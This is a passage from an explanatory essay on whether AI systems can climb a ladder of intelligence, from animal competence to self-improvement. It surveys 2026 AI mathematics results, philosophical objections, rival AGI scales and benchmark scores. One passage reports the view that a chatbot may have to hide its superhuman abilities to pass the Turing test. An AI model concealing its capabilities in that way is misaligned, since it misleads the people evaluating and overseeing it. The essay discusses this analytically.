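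Astra solved only two of the problems, or 3 per cent, but Lovelace's claim allows no exceptions. Nobody knew how to solve those two, so nobody could have told Astra how. The score probably understates what Astra can do, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture in May 2026 took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and the Lean version later ran to 1.2 million lines.

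### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in this release. OpenAI was not working within Epoch's budget or rules, so these solutions don't change Astra's score.

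About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Human readers have to check the rest, and some have already failed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals within days. One manuscript had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and two others relied on it. OpenAI revised another fourteen. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

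Mathematicians have checked only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports he found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

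Even after a computer has checked a proof in Lean, somebody has to make sure that the formal statement it proves is the one mathematicians care about. This is fairly easy for one of the most striking results, which concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function, meaning the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood ones, they all lie in a strip where the real part of the input is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that the real part is always exactly 1/2. The model proved that the real part is never above 7/8, whereas nobody had previously proved any fixed bound below 1. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, and that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

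Checking was less straightforward for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI announced a solution in September. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

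*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (ACS, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on Navier–Stokes, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. If the allegation is true, the model's solution is much weaker evidence that a machine can originate something, even if the proof is correct.

### Claims since October

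OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One extends a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about rotating a thin needle in as little space as possible, to any number of dimensions. Another would overturn the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted assumption about how quickly a computer can solve certain logic problems. Two of the people who proposed it, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are examining the disproof with Ryan Williams. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they insisted their involvement doesn't certify the result.

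The remaining claim was that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the strict mathematical sense. On 10 November five physicists whom OpenAI had convened said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, rejects the claim that the proof solves half of the corresponding Millennium problem and finds few new ideas in it.

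The biggest and newest claim is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November and made with the company's Claude model. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), citing another newspaper, reports that researchers had verified it by the following Monday. The report is second-hand and the result is very recent, so it's too early to rely on it. The same article reports that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, from OpenAI's October release, had not yet been checked in late November.

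On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the president of the American Mathematical Society published Alessandro Masullo's proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had chosen to work without AI. *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026) reports that within eight hours several mathematicians had used AI models to help find errors in the proof.

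### Whether recombination counts as originality

Someone could accept every verified proof and still argue that the model only recombined human ideas, and there is some evidence for this. Leech and colleagues describe the zeta proof as mostly making two existing methods work together, although it also includes a new technique. The Yang–Mills proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built.

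But mathematicians also build on each other's work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a solution in the training data to combining known techniques in a new way, and accept that the latter can be legitimate research. If combining techniques this way counts as original when a person does it, it should also count when a machine does. A stricter test, such as producing a theory that opens up a new field, would exclude nearly all mathematicians.

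Being hard to understand is not enough for the proofs to pass the Lovelace test, which is about whether the makers can explain how the machine produced its output, not whether readers can follow it. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Those not yet understood included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, although this proof came with a Lean certificate. Some of the manuscripts may also be hard to understand because they are badly written, and a clearer version of the same proof would be no less original.

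Lovelace's objection is stronger when applied to choosing problems. Bloom chose the Erdős problems in Epoch's set, but a self-improving machine would have to choose its own. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the problems in the October release, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't easily tell how much its staff chose.

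Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, because a computer can check an answer regardless of how it was found. The results contradict the claim that machines can't originate anything, but they don't show that a machine could originate something in every domain.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and fixed rules for deriving statements from them. A system is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction in it. The argument goes roughly like this:

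1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the same mathematical statements as a human mathematician. Because the machine follows fixed rules, its proofs correspond to those of some formal system, F.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove G. The method works for any formal system that includes basic arithmetic.
3. If F could prove G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G.
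4. That makes G true, and the mathematician can see that it is true by following this reasoning.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the original assumption. The same reasoning applies to any machine.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. His argument is about behaviour, unlike worries about understanding, because he identifies a statement that the human can prove and the machine can't.

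The weak point is the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To prove more than the machine can, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F has to capture everything the mathematician can prove, and nobody has written down such a system, let alone shown that it is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument.

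Nobody knows that humans are consistent, and brilliant people have been wrong about the consistency of their own systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be the laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his axioms led to a contradiction.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that he was interested in what they would accept after careful thought. But correcting the errors they find doesn't prove that none remain, and machines can correct errors too. Turing had already pointed out in 1947 that these theorems set no limit on how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make mistakes.

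The philosopher C. H. Whiteley used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" to show how little follows from a limitation of this sort. Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude that Lucas is less intelligent than his readers. Gödel himself was more cautious than Lucas. In 1951 he said that either the human mind surpasses any machine, or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve.

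Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would have little to do with self-improvement. It concerns one peculiar statement for each machine, and a machine that couldn't prove its own statement could still design a better machine. Every proof in Lean is a derivation in a formal system subject to Gödel's theorem, but that didn't stop Astra from solving problems no human had solved.

### Machines that pass for animals but not people

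Bringsjord has also argued that AI can get as far as animals but not people. In 2000 he, Caporale and Noel adapted the Total Turing Test, in which the judge can look at the contestants as well as question them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had introduced it to test whether a robot could pass for a person. Bringsjord and his colleagues replaced the person with an animal, so that a judge might have to tell a rat from a robot rat. They proposed separate tests for rats, cats, dogs and so on. They thought these would measure AI better than Turing's original test, because AI seemed able to produce an artificial animal but not an artificial person.

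Naming the animal makes the lowest level of the ladder much less vague. But the claim that machines cannot become persons needs a separate argument, and much of Bringsjord's case concerns consciousness and free will. In his 1992 book *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, he expected machines to pass harder and harder versions of the Turing test without ever becoming persons. If that is the only limit, it would not stop a machine from climbing the ladder. The physicist David Deutsch also draws a sharp line between people and animals, but thinks a program could cross it.

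Some of Bringsjord's other arguments do concern behaviour. He has argued that no computer could have a mathematician's expertise in infinitary logic, which deals with infinitely long formulas. But no mathematician can write out such a formula either. Mathematicians reason about these formulas using finite descriptions, and a computer can work with those too.

Bringsjord's view also fits poorly with events since 2000, because fluent chatbots came before any robot that could pass for a rat.

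### Feser on concepts

In 2026 the philosopher Edward Feser, who works in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, replied to the Nature comment in which Chen and colleagues credited language models with general intelligence. He argued that even impressive behaviour doesn't show that a machine grasps concepts. In his view, grasping a concept is different from having a picture or a word. Any picture of a triangle shows a triangle of some particular shape, while the concept covers every triangle. A word is just a mark or a sound until somebody uses it to mean something.

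Feser has long defended a related argument by the philosopher James Ross, which uses an example of Saul Kripke's. Imagine a calculator that has never been given a number as large as 57. Its answers so far fit addition, but they fit "quaddition" equally well, which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. You could test it on 68 + 57, but there would always be larger numbers left untested. Ross held that no physical fact about the calculator settles which function it is computing, whereas a person who adds is definitely adding. He concluded that thinking cannot be entirely physical.

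A critic can reply that a person's past answers, and everything a scientist could observe in that person's brain, are also consistent with quaddition. Feser accepts this and concludes that there is more to thought than the brain. But people usually decide whether a child understands addition by watching the child add.

Feser has a stronger case when a machine has learned to imitate human writing. You would expect such a machine to sound as if it understood whether or not it did, so fluent conversation is weak evidence that it grasps anything. A correct proof of an open problem is better evidence, because there was no human proof to imitate. It still isn't conclusive, since Feser could say that the machine found the proof by manipulating symbols without grasping the concepts involved.

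The forecast doesn't depend on who is right. A calculator that gives 125 for 68 + 57 is equally useful whether or not it is really adding. A lack of concepts would stop machines from reaching the top level only if it made them fail at some task that self-improvement requires, and Feser doesn't identify one in his argument.

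## The case that intelligence has no single ladder

Some people reject the idea of a single ladder, which both sides of the debate over whether machines will reach the top level usually accept. They argue that intelligence consists of many abilities that don't come in one order, so a machine can be far better than people at one task while being far worse than a squirrel at another. If they are right, you can't infer much from a machine's level about its other abilities or what it will do next.

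### What makes three tests a ladder

Three tests form a ladder only if every machine that passes a higher one also passes the lower ones. Social scientists call this a Guttman scale. Height works this way, since anyone taller than 180 centimetres is also taller than 170. Of the eight possible combinations of passes and failures on three tests, only four fit a ladder: passing none, only the lowest, the lowest two, or all three.

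The three-level ladder already has two possible exceptions: a chatbot that passes the Turing test but has no body, and an AI that is a brilliant engineer but can't pass for a person. A few exceptions wouldn't matter much to a forecaster, but the critics think there will be many.

### Kelly and the ladder of evolution

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argues against a single ladder of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog, The Technium. He compares the ladder to an old picture of evolution in which fish lead to reptiles, reptiles to mammals and mammals to humans, each more evolved than the last. Kelly calls both pictures unscientific. He prefers a diagram by David Hillis of the University of Texas, which uses DNA to arrange species on a disc, with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim. Cockroaches, ferns and people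 all come from three billion years of unbroken reproduction, so none is more evolved than the others.

Kelly says there is no scientific evidence for a single order of intelligence that would rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, but is dim in other ways.

The squirrel is a better argument than the disc because it shows that a ranking by one ability can contradict a ranking by another. The disc shows only that species are equally evolved, which doesn't rule out ranking them by ability. A cheetah and a snail are equally evolved, but the cheetah is faster.

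Kelly also expected trade-offs to prevent any one machine from being best at everything. Machines as a group beat the human body at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He thought a mind designed to do everything would do nothing very well. Language models are evidence against this, since one model can converse, write programs and, in the case of GPT-6 Astra, solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. But a model with a wide range of abilities can still be much better at some tasks than others, so his main point still holds.

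His essay lists possible minds, several of which concern self-improvement. One can imagine a greater mind but can't make it. Another can make a greater mind, but the process stops there. A third can make a greater mind that can make a still greater one, which is what Good's intelligence explosion requires. The ladder's top level treats self-improvement as one ability, but a machine might have only part of it.

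### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale of intelligence could work. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. To give a machine one overall score, you would have to sort these goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. They think any way of doing this would be arbitrary. If one model of intelligence gives a machine a score of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will give a very different score.

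Using humans as the standard doesn't get around this. People learn to speak easily but struggle with abstract logic and are slow at arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling. A forecaster could answer that people want to know when machines will be able to do human work. That is a good reason to compare machines with people at particular jobs, but it doesn't settle how to combine the results.

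The philosopher Susan Schneider calls chatbots "savant systems" because they are superhuman at some things and well below human at others. Building on her work, Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with combinations of strengths and weaknesses that people rarely see in each other. In their view, the Turing test measures how familiar a machine seems when it talks. A chatbot may therefore have to hide its superhuman abilities to pass, and could become more capable without becoming more likely to pass. Schneider warns that superintelligence could surprise people who expect AI to act just like them first.

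Whether intelligence is a single scale also affects how to interpret mistakes. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of leading language models that miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". On a single scale, one mistake like that might put a model below a schoolchild. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without leading anyone to conclude that people lack general intelligence. They also caution that a high IQ score may go with wider abilities in people but doesn't show that a machine has them.

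This is fair, but it makes forecasting harder. If no single result means much, forecasters need many tests and still have to decide which failures matter. Miscounting letters is harmless in a chat but could ruin a program that an AI is writing to train its successor.

P. D. Magnus takes a similar view in *Turing cycles*, his reply to Chen and colleagues' *Nature* comment. He describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI has it in one sense but not in another. He adds that the history of twentieth-century intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one sort of thing.

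The ladder partly avoids this objection because it is based on whether a machine passes particular tests, not on whether it has human-level intelligence. But anyone who uses the ladder to draw wider conclusions about a machine makes the assumption that Magnus criticises.

### What correlated scores can tell a forecaster

A forecaster can accept that intelligence has many parts and still use a rough order, as long as the parts tend to improve together. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test will probably do well on others.

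Something similar seems to be true of AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities correlate closely with the amount of computation used in initial training. The paper also scores two of OpenAI's models on ten mental abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 would mean that a system matches a well-educated adult.

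| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and equally well on the other three. GPT-5 is therefore ahead however much each ability counts. So you can rank some pairs of machines even if intelligence has no single scale. But when each member of a pair is better at something, as with a squirrel and a chatbot, the ranking depends on how much weight you give each ability.

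Two sets of scores can be strongly correlated and still be far apart. Suppose that three successive models score 20, 40 and 60 per cent on a law exam, and 2, 4 and 6 per cent when they control a robot in a kitchen. The scores are perfectly correlated, but the latest model still performs badly in the kitchen. If the relationship holds, a forecaster can use the exam results to predict progress in the kitchen. It may not hold if developers change their methods, and progress in one skill doesn't always bring progress in another. Chess programs improved for fifty years without becoming able to hold a conversation.

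Correlations also depend on the choice of tests. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, often consist of written questions. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, tests expert-level academic knowledge. A model that does well on one such test will probably do well on another, but that is weak evidence about abilities neither test covers. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes train models on material very similar to the tests, which can raise several scores without making the model more capable in general.

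You can't measure how an ability correlates with others if every model gets the same score on it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so comparing them doesn't show which other abilities would improve along with memory storage. A forecaster has the same problem with the self-improving level unless some of the machines being compared can improve themselves and others can't.

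Hector Zenil of King's College London led a team that tested how well language models find patterns in data and make predictions from them. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that some newer models did worse than older ones. Zenil wanted to avoid basing the test on human intelligence, and he defines superintelligence, unusually, as flawless abstraction and prediction. His results show that a different test can reverse the models' order, though they don't prove that AI is getting worse.

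### Rival scales

Several organisations have proposed more detailed scales than the three-level ladder. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, whose conference version is *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. The lowest level of AI, "Emerging", is equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A September 2025 revision of the paper renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional".

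Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue is narrow but Exceptional, whereas the three-level ladder puts it at the bottom because it did a single task. The chatbots of September 2023 were general but only Emerging, despite being Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays. Rating performance and generality separately is more informative than one ranking, but it doesn't settle how to weight different tasks. A general system has to reach a level on "most" cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and how many a system must pass.

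They also have a separate scale for autonomy, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works by itself. People can choose to use a very capable system as a mere tool. The three-level ladder mixes capability with autonomy, because its top level requires both the ability to improve a program and freedom from human direction.

OpenAI's scale has five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from a company document that Bloomberg reproduced. Innovators can help with invention, and AI at the final stage can do the work of an organisation. According to PYMNTS, a news site, OpenAI thought in July 2024 that it was at the first stage and approaching the second. It expected that agents could act for a user over several days.

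Conversation is therefore the lowest level of OpenAI's scale but the middle level of the three-level ladder. OpenAI's order is also questionable, because a model that solves an open mathematical problem has arguably done some of an innovator's work, even if you wouldn't trust it to act for you for several days.

The OECD rates AI systems on nine separate scales, each with five levels, rather than placing them in a single order. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The published ratings describe systems from the time of GPT-4o (2024), so they are of little use for judging current models.

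Even within one of these scales, a system can be strong in some abilities and weak in others. The OECD put both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body, while AIBO had a body and basic social perception but was worse at solving social problems. On the problem-solving scale, language models could handle questions in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could solve were closer to level 1.

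*An AI Learning Hierarchy* (Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, Communications of the ACM, 2024) ranks machines by how they learn. This differs from ranking them by self-improvement, because a machine can learn by a very advanced method that people designed and that it cannot change.

The table compares the three-level ladder with the four scales that rate what AI systems can do.

| Scale | What it ranks | Where it puts self-improvement |
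|---|---|---|
| Three-level ladder | Machines, by three tests | At the top |
| Levels of AGI | Performance against skilled adults, with narrow and general systems kept apart | At no level; mentions it as a possible risk |
| OpenAI's five stages | Kinds of work AI can do | At no stage; "innovators" comes closest |
| OECD indicators | Nine abilities, each on its own scale | Includes "continuous self-improvement" at level 4 of problem solving |
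| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten mental abilities, added into one score | Outside the score, as "Recursive AI" |

The OECD's phrase sounds like the top of the three-level ladder but describes a much less demanding ability. A system at the OECD's level 4 for problem solving learns from experience and does better next time, which it could do without changing its own design.

"Recursive AI" is much closer to the self-improving level. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that can carry out, without human input, all the research and development needed to create markedly more advanced AI. They list it among the strategically important types of AI that may come before or after AGI. If they are right, a forecaster can't assume that a machine will match a well-educated adult in every area before it can improve AI by itself.

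### How one score hides a weakness

Their ten-part score has an advantage over a test chosen to suit a particular model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, points out that psychologists had already specified the ten areas, so a developer can't drop the ones on which its system does badly. The paper also notes that covering ten areas doesn't show that a system can cope with new conditions.

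The total depends heavily on how you combine the parts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and nothing for storing long-term memories. Its speed still adds nine points to the total, and Reynolds asks whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent.

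GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 across knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics (97 per cent), and 28 out of 70 across the other seven abilities (40 per cent). The arithmetic mean of all ten scores is 57 per cent, but the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, would be zero because one of the scores is zero.

None of these figures is a mistake. The 97 per cent is a reasonable guide if you want a model to answer exam questions, but the zero matters more if you want it to learn a job over several months. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it.

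### One model on several tests

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model's results vary greatly from test to test. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's main collection of mathematical problems. Astra then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models.

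ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments on its own. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports two scores for Astra from the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because the software around the model was different.

| Test | Astra's score | What you might conclude from this score alone |
|---|---|---|
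| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Astra is an expert mathematician |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% | Astra can rarely solve important open problems by itself |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 62.7% | Astra is worse than people at learning unfamiliar games |
| ARC-AGI-3, software with OpenAI's features | 99.9% | Astra is about as good as people at learning unfamiliar games |

The first two rows both cover mathematics, but the Tier 4 problems have known answers, while the Erdős problems were open. Astra's Erdős score suggests that it was still far from doing research by itself, at least within Epoch's limits on time and money. Someone who judged it by Tier 4 might think it was close.

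On ARC-AGI-3, the standard software is the same for every company's model. The other version includes features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the material it can use as it works. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the related problem of using a strength to hide a weakness, such as giving a model a very long context to make up for its lack of long-term memory.

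ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing models. A business deciding what to buy may care more about 99.9 per cent, because customers use a model together with the software around it. For the self-improving level, it matters who designed that software. The extra 37 points came partly from human engineering if people designed it, but would be evidence of self-programming if Astra had found the weakness in its own set-up, designed the new features and tested them.

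The scores also suggest different levels for the same model. The Tier 4 result makes Astra look ready for the top level, at least in mathematics, although people chose the problems. The lower ARC-AGI-3 score raises doubts about the bottom level, which on the animal-competence reading depends on how well a machine adapts to unfamiliar surroundings. Neither test is conclusive, because neither involves a body or requires a model to change its own program. Tests of office work on a computer could suggest yet another level.

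A low score may not last, either. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. Within six months, models had improved enough to cast doubt on any conclusion that language models couldn't learn unfamiliar games. This supports the forecasters who use a rough order, because an ability that had lagged far behind largely caught up. But they couldn't have predicted the timing from models' mathematics scores.

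### Judging AI without a ladder

Some researchers want to stop asking how close machines are to humans. José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues published "The next Turing tests" in *Science* in August 2026. They want to judge AI by diversity, partnership and systemicity, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge to which one of the seven belongs.

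Under the diversity approach, researchers would ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes needs it to be accurate and to flag anything unclear, but doesn't need it to prove theorems. Researchers would describe each system by its profile, much as the OECD does, and would not try to say which was the most intelligent overall.

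Partnership is about whether working with AI makes people more capable or leads them to rely on it too much and lose their skills. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that current benchmarks neglect this because they mostly reward confident, definitive answers and seldom reward asking a useful question or helping someone learn. It also cites research in which improving an AI system's solo accuracy made the human-AI team less effective, because people found the more complex system harder to predict.

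Systemicity is about the effects on society as a whole. Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA* reports that the researchers want to test systems in simulated settings before release, to see who might benefit or be harmed. Hernández-Orallo says the aim is to find out whether a particular AI system will make society better off.

These are good questions for deciding whether to use AI, but two of them don't help forecast what machines will be able to do. A machine that could improve itself without people might be a terrible partner and very bad for society, yet still have reached the top level. A profile of abilities is more useful for forecasting. It could show whether a system can find flaws in its own design, write better code and test the result, and whether it can do so outside the subjects its developers chose. Forecasters could then track these abilities separately, without assuming that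 a system that converses well or excels at mathematics already has them.

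## Has AI passed the animal level?

Many roboticists think the animal level is the hardest for machines to reach, even though it is at the bottom of the ladder. They are using the animal-competence reading, which is about perceiving, moving and adapting. Whether machines can do routine tasks is a separate question, and the recent evidence on it comes mostly from computer work.

### Moravec's paradox

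In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of a robot that can beat grandmasters at chess, where finding the moves is easy but moving the pieces is hard.

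Moravec's explanation was that evolution has shaped the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement through about a billion years of experience of the world, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and walking feel easy because evolution has made everyone extremely good at them. Moravec thought reasoning was not all that difficult in itself, but that it feels hard because people are new to it. An engineer can write down the steps of a calculation, but not how she recognises a cup, because recognition is mostly unconscious.

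But how long evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard that ability is to engineer. Life existed for more than three billion years before any animal flew, whereas the Wright brothers built a working aeroplane about four years after they started. Their aeroplane couldn't land on a branch or catch an insect, though. Engineers can often copy one thing an animal does long before they can copy its whole range of skills.

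*Moravec's Paradox and self-driving cars* (Wei, 2014) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's version of the paradox. Pinker listed four things that a four-year-old does without effort but that engineers found extremely hard: recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. He expected machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. Computers now recognise faces and answer questions well. These abilities came before the other two because they need only a camera or a keyboard, which is why gardeners look safer today than receptionists.

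Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the same idea into advice on how to build AI. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that researchers should start with simple robots that sense and act in the real world. He thought language and reasoning would be fairly simple to add once a machine could move around and survive. Language models are evidence against working in that order, since they learned to converse without bodies, but not against his view that sensing and moving are hard.

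Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues from data. He has often said that AI is less intelligent than a cat, because text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. In talks he compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received:

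16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is crude because much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, and because children born blind still learn how objects behave. LeCun's proposal that machines should learn from video and other sensory data doesn't depend on the exact figure.

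### The embodied Turing test

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues including LeCun, proposed a test for animal competence called the embodied Turing test. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if researchers cannot distinguish its behaviour from that of the living animal. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. The test resembles the species-by-species tests that Bringsjord and his colleagues suggested in 2000, but Zador's group meant it as a research programme that would draw on what neuroscientists know about animal brains.

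The embodied Turing test inherits a flaw from Turing's game. A robot squirrel that never slipped would fail for being too good, just as a machine would fail Turing's game if its arithmetic were perfect. Under the competence reading of the ladder, a machine only has to do as well as the animal, so a robot could fail the embodied Turing test and still reach the animal level.

### Whether the examples were selected

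Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and see whether the tasks that people find hardest are the ones AI finds easiest. He thinks researchers discuss only the tasks that fit. These are some of his examples:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Noughts and crosses, judging how bright an image is | Playing football |
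| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers rarely study tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. With those left out, the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to support Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes a similar argument about memory, which is that people forget results that match their expectations. One of its examples of a task that is hard for both is protein folding, but DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted many protein structures accurately since 2020.

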